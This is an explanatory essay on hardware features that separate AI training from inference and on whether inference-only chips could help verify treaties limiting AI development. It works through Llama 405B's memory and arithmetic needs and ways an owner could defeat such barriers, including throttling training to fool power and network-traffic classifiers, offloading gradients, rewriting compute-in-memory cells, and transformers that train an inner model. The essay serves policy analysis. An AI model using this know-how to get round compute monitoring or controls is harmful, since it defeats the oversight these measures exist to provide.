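# Hardware features that distinguish AI training from inference, and which could serve as barriers

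## What training and inference are, and why anyone would separate them in hardware

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training uses data to adjust the weights until the outputs are good enough to use. Inference runs the network with its weights held fixed, as when a chatbot answers a question. Most of today's AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, can do both, so an owner can use the same rack of chips to serve customers by day and train a new model overnight.

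Some researchers who study international agreements about AI would like a chip that can only do inference. A state could then use AI freely, and its rivals would have less reason to fear that it was secretly building a more powerful system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists such chips among the tools whose development would have to start well before any treaty. Whether anyone could make one depends on what training needs that inference does not, and on how hard it is to supply what the chip lacks by other means.

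### One training step

Training repeats a short procedure a very large number of times. In the smallest possible network, a single weight *w* multiplies an input *x* to give an output *y* = *wx*. Suppose *w* is 2, the input is 3 and the right answer is 9. The forward pass computes the output from the input and gives 6. That is 3 too low, and squaring the difference gives an error of 9. The backward pass works from the output back to the input to find the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. Here the gradient is 2(*y* − 9)*x*, or −18, so raising *w* lowers the error. The update then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weight. If the multiple is 0.01, *w* becomes 2.18, the output rises to 6.54 and the error falls from 9 to about 6.

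Large networks have billions of weights in dozens of layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Training them follows the same procedure but needs a lot of memory, because the gradient for each weight depends on *x*, the value the weight multiplied during the forward pass. In a layered network these intermediate values are called activations, and the chip has to either store them until the backward pass reaches the layer that used them or recompute them at that point. Most developers' software also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients, called the optimizer state, and uses them to decide how far to move the weight.

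A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so developers divide the work among many chips. In a common arrangement, each chip or group of chips holds its own copy of the network, processes a share of the examples and computes a gradient from them. The chips then exchange and average these gradients before updating the weights, so that every copy changes in the same way. A gradient has one number for every weight, so the chips must exchange a large amount of data at every step.

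### One inference request

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user sends a prompt, the chip runs a forward pass over all the prompt's tokens together. It stores data for each token, called keys and values, in a KV cache for use in processing later tokens. The pass produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass on that new token alone, using the cached keys and values from all the tokens before it. This repeats until the answer is complete.

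Inference does not compare the output with a right answer, so it has no error to reduce, computes no gradient and leaves the weights unchanged. Apart from the cache, the chip can overwrite each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so inference on them also needs fast links within a group of chips, but only the answer has to leave the group.

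### The parts of an accelerator

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and AI chips, called accelerators, devote much of their circuitry to this. Their multipliers take pairs of numbers, often only 8 or 16 bits long, and pass the products to accumulators, which add them up. An accumulator usually has more bits than the numbers being multiplied, because small rounding errors can accumulate in a sum of thousands of terms.

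The chip keeps the numbers it is currently using in SRAM, a small, very fast memory on the same piece of silicon. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, is slower but holds far more. It usually stores the weights and the KV cache, and during training also the activations and optimizer state. The interconnect carries data between chips, and a pod is a group of chips with fast links to each other.

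A designer could hinder training by limiting almost any of these parts, through less memory, narrower accumulators, slower links, or weights that the owner cannot overwrite. Inference would still work to some degree under each of these limits.

### Kinds of training

Training covers several activities that make different demands on a chip. Pre-training starts from random weights and uses an enormous amount of data to produce a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at chemistry. When fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, each step makes much the same demands as a pre-training step, but the whole job takes far fewer steps.

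Fine-tuning with an adapter leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of extra ones. The best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin tables to a large table of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of width 8 for that table holds 65,536, or one for every 256 original weights. The backward pass still runs through the frozen layers, but the chips only need to store optimizer state and exchange gradients for the adapter's weights.

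In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task. A program or a second model scores them, and training then updates the model to make the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computation.

A barrier may therefore stop one kind of training and miss another. Slow links that would cripple the pre-training of a large model might barely affect someone who trains an adapter. How much this matters depends on which models already exist. Scher and Thiergart reason that as long as nobody has built a dangerous model, making one requires pre-training, which tends to need the most computation and is therefore easier to monitor. Once generally capable models are in circulation, fine-tuning one could be enough. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the same gap in rules that license training runs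 by size, because a developer can improve an existing model with fine-tuning that stays under the threshold. Companies already publish the weights of capable models, so a chip that prevented only pre-training would still let people fine-tune those models.

### What an AI agreement would gain

Such a chip could help enforce a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²², while people kept using existing AI systems. Monitors would first have to find out whether a chip was running an existing model or training a new one, a check that would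 be unnecessary for a chip built so that it could not train. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, and at first inspectors would have continuing physical access. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips because these would allow more use with fewer inspections.

Inspectors might instead try to recognise training from the outside. This works when the owner cooperates. Ansari reports classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them on owners who disguise their work, which may be easy to do. Scher and Thiergart give the example of training that uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference that uses 20%. The owner could slow training down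 to 20% to match. The run would then need twice as much time or twice as many chips, which a government that badly wanted the result might well accept.

Access to chips could also be a reward for joining an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names access to advanced chips as a key incentive in each of the four arrangements it sets out, and Scher and colleagues would likewise offer members AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that agreements to share resources, including AI chips, are limited mainly by whether the recipient can credibly show that it will not use them against the sender. An inference-only chip would remove part of that worry. The recipient could still run a harmful model trained elsewhere, so the argument for such chips assumes that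 the main danger lies in making new models. Inference-only chips would nonetheless be a worthwhile reward, since McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* describes a shift in AI computing expenditure from training towards inference.

Few people have explicitly proposed chips that cannot train AI models. Ansari's taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI includes licences, off-switches and limits on the links between chips, but not chips of this kind. Scher and Thiergart do call for them, on the condition that owners have no practical way to use them for prohibited work. They expect development and testing to take at least two years, and mass production to take longer still, and they concede that the task may be "effectively impossible". One difficulty is that researchers keep improving training methods, and could design new ones around whatever these chips can still do.

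A version for consumer devices comes from Plan A, the central policy in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, it would leave present-day phones and laptops alone, because training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all those in the world. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, governments might put it under a cap-and-trade system, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them, or both.

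Experts disagree widely about how feasible hardware controls are in general. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives estimates for hardware that states could use to check on each other. The most optimistic is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is totally impossible.

### Physical barriers, cost barriers and locks

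"This chip cannot train" can mean several things, and how much a treaty could rely on the claim depends on which one is meant. A physical barrier is a missing circuit or memory that nobody can restore after manufacture. For example, if a chip's weights are fixed in its wiring at the factory, its owner cannot rewrite them. A second kind of barrier leaves training possible but makes it take more time, chips or money, as slow links between pods do. A lock uses firmware, fuses, keys or a sealed enclosure to disable a capability that the chip still has. Under offline licensing, a scheme that Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, but anyone who defeats the lock can restore its full speed.

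A barrier that makes training physically impossible on one chip may only make it more expensive for a data centre. If a chip lacks the operations for a backward pass, its owner could send that part of the work to other chips or approximate it with the operations that remain. Scher and Thiergart think a highly competent adversary would probably manage this. A handicapped chip imposes its penalty on every training run, whereas a method for breaking a lock, once found, may work on every chip of the same design.

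How large a penalty has to be depends on the opponent. Scher and Thiergart assume a state that has physical access to the chips, spends billions of dollars on AI, and would perhaps spend billions more on getting round the controls. Against such a state, they want violations to cost orders of magnitude more than they otherwise would, for example by making a prohibited run take over 100 times as long.

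The effect of even a penalty of that size depends on the number of chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would take about a month to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A hundredfold penalty would raise that to about eight years. But a state with 100,000 chips under the same penalty would again need only about a month, provided the work divided evenly among them.

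Companies under domestic law are easier to constrain than states because they have fewer resources, mostly obey the rules, and have employees who may report them if they don't. Scher and Thiergart think some existing inference chips, which lack the operations for a backward pass, could already be very useful for constraining companies. For treaties, they warn against reading too much into industry habits. A company may choose one training method over another just to save some money, which is weak evidence that a government could not use the other.

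## How much memory and arithmetic each workload needs

Limiting a chip's memory or multipliers can hinder training without hindering inference only if inference needs much less of the limited resource. Anyone can calculate the difference for a model whose dimensions are public.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives both its design and the details of its training run. Stronger models have long since overtaken it. The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, meaning that each token passes between layers as a list of 16,384 numbers. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, the computation for each token draws on the keys and values of earlier tokens. The feed-forward part processes each token separately and contains most of the weights. A layer holds about 3.19 billion weights, so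 all 126 hold 401.7 billion. The tables that turn tokens into numbers at the start, and numbers back into tokens at the end, add 4.2 billion. The total is 405.8 billion, which Meta gives as 405 billion.

### Operations per token

For each token in a forward pass, the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total. These two operations per weight come to 810 billion per token for Llama 405B.

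The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Suppose a weight *w* in the middle of the network multiplied a value *x* on the way forward. When the backward pass reaches *w*, the chip has already found *g*, the rate at which the error changes with that layer's output. It multiplies *g* by *x* to get the gradient for *w*. It also multiplies *g* by *w* to get the rate at which the error changes with *x*, which it uses to calculate the gradients in the layer below. It adds each product to a running total, so the backward pass takes two multiplications and two additions per weight, or four operations.

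*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the same rule: training a model with *N* weights takes about 6*N* operations per token, of which the forward pass accounts for 2*N*. For Llama 405B, the total is 2.43 trillion operations per token. Multiplying by the 15.6 trillion tokens of its pre-training gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the total in Meta's report. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other in attention, which grows with the length of the text. Meta used sequences of 8,192 tokens for most of the run. At that length, this work adds about 0.1 trillion operations per token, or 4%, according to a formula in *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code.

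Training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it, which is a small difference for a hardware barrier to rely on. A chip fast enough to read prompts at 3,000 tokens per second can do enough arithmetic to train on about 1,000 tokens per second. In practice the difference in time can be smaller. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) reports that one layer of a 22-billion-weight model took 7.7 milliseconds for the forward pass and 11.9 for the backward pass, so training took about 2.5 times as long as the forward pass alone. The software saved time by doing part of the backward arithmetic while data was travelling between chips.

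When a model writes a reply, unlike when it reads a prompt, the chip has to fetch every weight from memory again for each new token. With 16-bit weights, it does one operation per byte fetched. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates that an H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, so nearly all its multipliers sit idle. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. But each conversation has its own KV cache, and for Llama 405B, Singh's formula gives only 16 operations per byte of cache fetched.

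A designer could therefore remove many of a chip's multipliers without slowing the writing of long replies much, while training would slow almost in proportion. Reading long prompts would also slow down, because arithmetic is the bottleneck there too. A developer could make up for the missing multipliers with more chips, so removing them would create a cost barrier.

The rule of six operations applies only to the weights that a token uses. Llama 405B uses all of its weights for every token, but many newer models do not. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts its training at 250 billion operations per token, about a tenth of the paper's figure for Llama 405B. All 671 billion weights still have to be in memory, so memory is a larger part of what training such models requires.

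### Sixteen bytes per weight

Llama 405B takes up 810 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight. A machine with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, so Meta ran the model on two machines. Storing every weight in one byte would halve its size to 405 GB. Meta's 8-bit version converts most of the feed-forward weights and leaves the rest of the model at 16 bits, so it takes up about 490 GB and fits on one machine.

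Training needs several more numbers for each weight. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) itemises them for mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer, which was the usual set-up then and largely remains so. Adam, a rule for turning gradients into updates, keeps one running average of each weight's gradients and another of their squares. It moves the weight by a small multiple of the first divided by the square root of the second, so a weight whose gradients are always small still moves by a useful amount. In mixed precision, the chip runs the forward and backward passes with 16-bit numbers, which is fast, and keeps 32-bit numbers for values that have to build up slowly over many steps.

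For each weight, memory has to hold:

- the 16-bit weight (2 bytes)
- its gradient (2 bytes)
- a 32-bit master copy of the weight, because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number (4 bytes)
- the average of the gradients (4 bytes)
- the average of their squares (4 bytes)

The sum is 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.48 TB for Llama 405B. That is eight times the memory the weights alone take up at 16 bits each, and sixteen times what they take up at 8 bits.

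Other counts are higher because they include gradients in 32 bits, which Meta used when adding them up to keep training stable. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (Fujii, Watanabe and Yokota, 2024) counts 18 bytes per parameter, or 7.3 TB. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many chips, counts the gradients in both 16 and 32 bits, which makes 20 bytes per parameter, or 8.1 TB.

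These figures add up what a standard method stores, and another method may store less. *CoLLiE* (2023), a paper on a software library for training, measured memory use, including activations and working space, at about 30 bytes per weight with Adam but only 2.1 with a method that applies each gradient as soon as the chip computes it and then discards it. Adding up Adam's needs therefore doesn't show that a chip with little memory could not train, which would require proving that no method could manage with less.

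### Activations and recomputation

The 16 bytes leave out activations, whose size depends on how much text the chips process at once. Korthikanti and colleagues went through a layer operation by operation and counted what the backward pass needs from the forward pass. Their formula for the bytes per layer is

*sbh* × (34 + 5*as*/*h*)

where *s* is the length of each sequence in tokens, *b* the number of sequences processed together, *h* the width, and *a* the number of attention heads, which are separate comparisons that the attention part makes side by side.

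The 34 is a count of bytes per token for each unit of width. It covers sixteen 16-bit numbers and two one-byte records of which values the software has randomly switched off, a technique common in older models. The second term comes from attention. Each head scores every token against every other, so the tables of scores grow with the square of the sequence length. Llama 405B has 128 heads, so at 8,192 tokens the second term is 320, and the tables would take up 5.4 TB for a single sequence, nearly as much as the whole training state.

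Developers avoid storing these tables by recomputing them during the backward pass. For GPT-3, an earlier model with 175 billion weights, Korthikanti and colleagues calculated that this would reduce activation memory by 70% and increase arithmetic by 2.7%. According to Hugging Face, most training software now does this routinely. Llama 405B's remaining activations take up 34 × 8,192 × 16,384 × 126 bytes, or 575 GB, for one sequence.

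The formula describes GPT-style layers, and Llama's differ somewhat. Their feed-forward part uses three weight matrices instead of two, which leaves more activations to store, and they don't use dropout, which randomly switches off activations. Fujii and colleagues adapted the formula to Llama's design, which changes the 34 to 38.25 and the total to 647 GB. They also tested their memory estimates in 454 runs on models with the design of the 8-billion- and 70-billion-weight Llamas. Every run with an estimate below 80% of a chip's memory fitted. The 405B figure applies the formula to a larger model than any they tested.

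A developer short of memory can go further and store only the input to each layer, which takes 2 bytes for each unit of width. For the same sequence, this takes 34 GB instead of 575 GB. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the chips repeat that layer's forward pass from its stored input, use the activations to compute gradients, and discard them before moving down to the next layer. Only one layer's activations, less than 5 GB, are in memory at any time.

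Recomputation requires a second forward pass, which raises the arithmetic by a third, from six operations per weight to eight. Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30 to 40% more running time. A limit that only forced recomputation would do almost nothing to stop an opponent who might accept a run a hundred times as long.

A developer can also use larger batches without adding memory. Meta updated the weights roughly once every 16 million tokens, which is about 2,000 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Storing the activations for all of those sequences at once would have taken more than a million gigabytes. But the chips can process a few sequences at a time, add each new gradient to a running total, and update the weights once at the end. The memory needed for activations then depends on how many sequences are in progress at once, which can be as few as one per copy of the model.

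### The KV cache

Inference also needs a lot of memory. For every token in a conversation, each of Llama 405B's 126 layers stores keys and values for eight heads, with 128 numbers in each key or value. At 2 bytes per number, this takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about 0.5 MB per token.

Training takes more memory per token than the cache does. Each token's activations take 70 MB, or 4 MB if the chips store only the layer inputs. The chips can discard activations once the backward pass has used them, but a server must keep the cache available for as long as the conversation continues, and it handles many conversations at once. Llama 405B accepts up to 131,072 tokens, and a conversation of that length has a cache of 68 GB. About 96 such caches fill as much memory as the entire 6.48 TB training state, or 84 if the total includes the 16-bit weights, which a working server must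 also hold. Most conversations are far shorter. At 4,000 tokens each, about 3,100 would fill the same space, not counting the weights.

Llama's cache is also large by current standards. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values to about 70 KB per token, according to Zhao and colleagues, so a conversation of 131,072 tokens takes up 9 GB. Its training state would take up 10.7 TB at 16 bytes for each of its 671 billion weights, as much as nearly 1,200 such conversations. Kimi-Linear, a 48-billion-weight model, reduces the cache further by keeping a fixed-size summary in most of its layers instead of a growing cache. *KV-LTM* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for AI assistants, calculates that the model's remaining layers add only 8 KB per token.

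These designs widen the gap between the memory needs of training and inference, which would make a memory limit less burdensome for inference. Longer conversations narrow that gap. Singh says models that reason at length before answering are pushing requests from thousands of tokens towards hundreds of thousands or a million. At a million tokens, the cache for a single Llama 405B conversation would be 516 GB.

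The following figures are for Llama 405B with one training sequence or one full-length conversation in progress.

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 2,430 billion (3,240 billion with full recomputation) | 810 billion |
| Weights, 16-bit | 810 GB | 810 GB (405 GB at 8 bits) |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 810 GB | none |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 1,620 GB | none |
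| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 3,240 GB | none |
| Activations, 8,192 tokens | 575 GB (34 GB with full recomputation) | under 5 GB, overwritten layer by layer |
| KV cache, 131,072 tokens | none | 68 GB |
| **Total memory** | **7.1 TB (6.5 TB with full recomputation)** | **0.9 TB (0.5 TB at 8 bits)** |

### Whether a cap on memory could spare inference

A government could cap the memory on each chip or the memory in a whole installation, and the two would have very different effects.

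A cap on each chip's memory would probably hurt inference more than training. Developers already spread large training runs over thousands of chips, and they can spread the training state just as widely. Rajbhandari and colleagues showed how to divide it so that no chip duplicates what another holds. The training state for a model with a trillion weights takes up 16 TB, or 16 GB per chip when divided among 1,024 chips. Dividing it this way adds about 50% to the data that the chips exchange.

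Suppose every chip had 8 GB of memory, a tenth of what an H100 has. Meta trained Llama 405B on up to 16,384 chips, and that many 8 GB chips would still have 131 TB in total, twenty times the training state. But serving the model at 16 bits would take more than 100 of them, compared with the 16 chips Meta used, and they would have to exchange data for every token they produced.

The owner could also keep the training state in ordinary server memory, which is slower than a chip's own memory but cheap and plentiful. *RAST* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes keeping the optimizer state there as common practice. DeepSpeed's *Memory Requirements*, the documentation for a widely used training library, estimates that for a model with about 3 billion weights on eight chips, this cuts each chip's share from 15.9 GB to 5.3 GB, which is just the size of the 16-bit weights. Apart from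 activations, each chip then holds no more than it would for inference. Rajbhandari and colleagues note that the transfers took up to half of the training time in some early systems. Korthikanti and colleagues consider such methods less efficient for very large runs and better suited to fine-tuning on limited hardware, but fine-tuning is enough for someone who starts from a capable published model.

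Under a cap on an installation's total memory, including server memory, the installation could run a model about eight times as large as the largest it could train by the standard method, because inference takes 2 bytes per weight and training takes 16. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Together these GPUs have 1.28 TB of memory, which is enough to run Llama 405B with six full-length conversations at once but only a fifth of what standard training of that model requires.

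The same 16 chips could hold the 0.96 TB of training state for a model with 60 billion weights. If they ran at 40% of their top speed and recomputed activations, they would take about 37 years to pre-train that model on as much text as Llama was trained on, but only about two hours to fine-tune all its weights on 100 million tokens. An installation of this size is already too slow for large-scale pre-training, so the memory cap would mainly limit the size of model that the owner could fine-tune. Adapters and other methods that need less memory would raise that limit.

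In large installations, inference can take more memory than the model's training state, because a company with many thousands of users must store their conversations and many copies of the weights. If a regulator set the cap just below 6.48 TB to stop anyone from training Llama 405B by the standard method, a service running the model at 16 bits could hold no more than 83 full-length conversations at a time. A cap high enough for a popular service would also allow training.

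## Whether a chip built for the forward pass can compute gradients

A cap on memory separates training from inference poorly. A designer could instead leave out circuits, but this can't block most of the backward pass without also blocking inference, because the forward and backward passes both consist almost entirely of multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers.

### The backward pass through one layer

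Most of a layer's work is to multiply its input *X* by its weights *W*, which gives the output *Y* = *XW*. *X* has a row for each token. *W* has a row for each number in the layer's input and a column for each number in its output. The backward pass starts from d*Y*, the rate at which the error changes with each number in *Y*, and computes d*X*, the corresponding rates for *X*, and d*W*, the gradient for the weights. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, derives both:

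d*X* = d*Y* · *W*ᵀ

d*W* = *X*ᵀ · d*Y*

The raised T stands for the transpose, which is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped.

In a small example, a single token has the input *x* = (1, 2), and the rows of *W* are (3, 0) and (1, 2). The forward pass combines the input with each column of *W*. The first column gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 and the second gives 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4, so *y* = (5, 4). Here d*Y* is (1, −1), so lowering the first output and raising the second would reduce the error. To find d*X*, the chip combines d*Y* with each row of *W*. This gives 1 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 3 and 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1, so d*X* = (3, −1). To find d*W*, it multiplies each input by each entry of d*Y*, which gives a matrix with the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Subtracting a tenth of this from *W* leaves the rows (2.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 2.2). The same input now produces (4.5, 4.5), so both outputs have moved in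 the direction that reduces the error.

Each of the three products takes the same number of multiplications. The multipliers that compute *Y* could also compute d*X* and d*W*, if the chip can deliver the right numbers to them.

### What else the chip must do

The chip has to read *W* in transposed order, multiply two matrices that both arrive at run time, compute some simple derivatives, and write the changed weights back to memory.

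How easily a chip can read its weights in transposed order depends mainly on its memory layout. *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* (2017) models a digital SRAM arranged for reading by rows, and estimates that using the transpose takes about eight times as many reads. Designers can avoid most of these extra reads. *Automatic Compiler Based FPGA Accelerator for CNN Training* (2019) describes a memory that stores the weights in a rotated pattern, so that the chip can read a single copy in either order. The same grid of multipliers then does the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. An owner whose chip has no such memory could keep a second, transposed copy of the weights, which takes another 2 bytes per weight.

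The derivatives are those of the simple functions that a network applies between multiplications. One of the most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its derivative is 1 where the input was positive and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of another, the sigmoid, is *y*(1 − *y*), where *y* is the output that the chip has already computed. Attention takes more work, but in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, Boué (2025) derives every gradient in a small GPT-like network by hand. Attention requires two matrix products in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, where some element-by-element arithmetic comes between them.

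Any chip that can load a new model can also write updated weights back to memory. This may be slow, since they may have to travel through the host computer.

Google's engineers worked through a similar list when they designed a training chip to follow TPUv1, their first AI chip, which was for inference. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) sums up the extra computation as "Backprop, transpose, derivatives". The new chip's multipliers could load their stored matrix transposed. A general-purpose arithmetic unit replaced the fixed circuit that computed the functions between multiplications, and the main memory connected to the rest of the chip instead of directly to the multipliers.

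### Attention already multiplies two run-time matrices

The formula for d*W* contains no weights, only *X* and d*Y*, which both depend on the training example. A chip whose multipliers always take one number from a stored table of weights therefore cannot compute d*W* directly. Such a chip could run the image-recognition networks of the 2010s, because their weights stay the same from one input to the next.

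In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, some of the matrices the chip multiplies are not fixed weights. In attention, the chip computes a query, a key and a value for each token, and stacks them into the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*. It multiplies *Q* by *K*ᵀ to score every token against every other, and a function called softmax turns each token's scores into proportions that add up to 1. The chip then multiplies the matrix of these proportions, *A*, by *V*. *Trilinear Compute-in-Memory Architecture for Energy-Efficient Transformer Acceleration* (Mia, Duan and colleagues, 2026) points out that all four matrices change with every input.

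The two matrix products in attention have the same form as the two in the backward pass. If software substitutes d*Y* for *Q* and *W* for *K*, *Q* · *K*ᵀ becomes d*Y* · *W*ᵀ, which is d*X*. If it substitutes *X*ᵀ for *A* and d*Y* for *V*, *A* · *V* becomes *X*ᵀ · d*Y*, which is d*W*. An attention head in Llama 405B works with lists of 128 numbers, while the layer is 16,384 wide, so software would have to cut the large matrices into strips and add up the partial results, as it already does for most large multiplications.

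A chip that can serve any transformer therefore has most of the hardware for computing gradients. The only other requirement is that software can use the multipliers without the softmax in between. A chip that ran attention as one fixed, uninterruptible sequence would not meet it.

Google's later chips fit this account. According to Jouppi and Swing (2023), the TPUv4 training chip has two of the cores used in the TPUv4i inference chip, twice the high-bandwidth memory, and a more elaborate network between chips. However, sharing a core saves design work, so Google's choice does not show that an inference core needs every feature of the shared core.

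Some designs compute attention without a general multiplier for matrices produced at run time. *A Digital SRAM-Based Compute-In-Memory Macro for Weight-Stationary Dynamic Matrix Multiplication* (2025) multiplies the query weights by the key weights in advance. The score for tokens *i* and *j* is then *x*ᵢ*Wx*ⱼᵀ, where *W* is the combined weight matrix and the only matrix the chip has to store. Mia and colleagues propose a transistor with two gates, one holding a weight and the other receiving a changing voltage, so that each cell multiplies three numbers instead of two. Neither design rules out gradients if the owner can choose the weights. If *W* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score becomes *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼᵀ, the dot product of two run-time vectors, and the owner can compute weight gradients by feeding in columns of *X* and d*Y* as though they were tokens.

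### Chips that keep the weights at the multipliers

Compute-in-memory chips, which store each weight in the cell that multiplies by it, are a more promising place for a barrier. In the analog version, the input is a voltage and the weight is the cell's conductance, so the current through the cell is their product. The currents from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire. Inputs enter along the rows and sums leave at the bottom of the columns. This layout computes *XW*, but computing d*Y* · *W*ᵀ with the same cells would require inputs to enter along the columns and sums to leave along the rows.

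Running such an array in reverse takes extra parts. *Fast offset corrected in-memory training* (2023) notes that an analog array can do the transposed multiplication if its inputs and outputs are swapped. SRAM arrays need more than this, so *DNN+NeuroSim V2.0* (2020), a simulator for such chips, gives them a second set of wires at right angles to the first, with its own readout circuits. An array built without these parts would work in only one direction.

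If a chip's cells are rewritable, being built for the forward pass does not physically prevent it from computing gradients. The owner can write *W*ᵀ into a spare array and send d*Y* through it to get d*X*. To get d*W*, the owner can write d*Y* into an array as weights and send *X*ᵀ through. Any matrix multiplication can be arranged as a forward pass through one layer, so the barrier depends on how quickly and how often the cells can be rewritten.

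Some kinds of memory cell are slow to write and wear out with repeated writing. Mia and colleagues report that writing a ferroelectric cell takes about 50 nanoseconds, while reading one takes 10. Writing also takes far more energy. The cells wear out after between a million and a trillion writes, depending on their quality. Training Llama 405B involved about a million weight updates, so the least durable cells would wear out after one such run, even if the owner computed all the gradients elsewhere. The most durable would last for about a million runs.

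Slow writing also makes inference difficult on these chips, because attention must write new keys and values to the array for every input. For BERT-Base, a small language model, Mia and colleagues calculate 75.5 million cell writes for one 512-token text. Designers have therefore looked for other ways to handle attention. X-Former, which Mia and colleagues describe, keeps the fixed weights in the slow cells and computes attention scores on a separate digital engine. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes a design that uses temporary scratch cells instead. In both cases, the chip again has a part that multiplies matrices produced at run time, and the owner might use that part to compute gradients.

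The slowdown in training would then depend on the size of the attention engine. Suppose the owner of a chip running Llama 405B has to compute d*X* and d*W* entirely on that engine. At 8,192 tokens, attention accounts for about 4% of the forward pass's arithmetic. If the engine is just fast enough to keep up with the rest of the chip at that length, each of the two products takes about 24 times as long as the forward pass. A training step then takes as long as about 50 forward passes, compared with three on an ordinary chip. Training is therefore about 17 times slower, well short of the hundredfold penalty that Scher and Thiergart want. An engine built to keep up at 131,072 tokens would be 16 times faster, and training would take only about 1.4 times as long as on an ordinary chip, so demand for longer conversations would weaken this barrier too.

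The argument fails if the cells cannot be rewritten. A chip with its weights fixed in the wiring might still compute a gradient on its attention engine, but it could not use that gradient to update its own weights.

### Transformers that carry out training steps

A manufacturer might let the owner rewrite the weights but restrict the software to loading a transformer and running it on a prompt. The owner could still estimate gradients by changing the weights slightly and comparing the errors, although *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) notes that working backwards is a much more efficient way to compute exact gradients. The owner could also load a transformer whose forward pass trains another model.

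The idea comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed and only its activations change. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) showed that a single attention layer, with the softmax removed and the right weights, gives exactly the prediction that a linear model would give after one training step on those examples.

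Suppose the inner model is a single weight *w* that starts at zero, and the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit the rule *y* = 2*x*. With a suitable step size, one training step adds 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1 to *w*, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 3. Attention reaches the same answer without computing *w*. It scores the new input against the two example inputs, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. It then multiplies each example answer by its score, adds the results to get 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and scales the sum by 0.1, which gives 3. A second layer can carry out a second step, which brings the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

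Later constructions handle more complicated inner models. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer with 2*L* layers can approximate *L* training steps on a two-layer network. In *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (2023), Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model inside a larger one called TinT. Because TinT cannot change its own weights during inference, it receives the inner model's weights as extra tokens at the start of the prompt and keeps them in its activations. Some of its layers run the inner model forward, others compute approximate gradients, and others apply the update. The remaining text then passes through the updated inner model.

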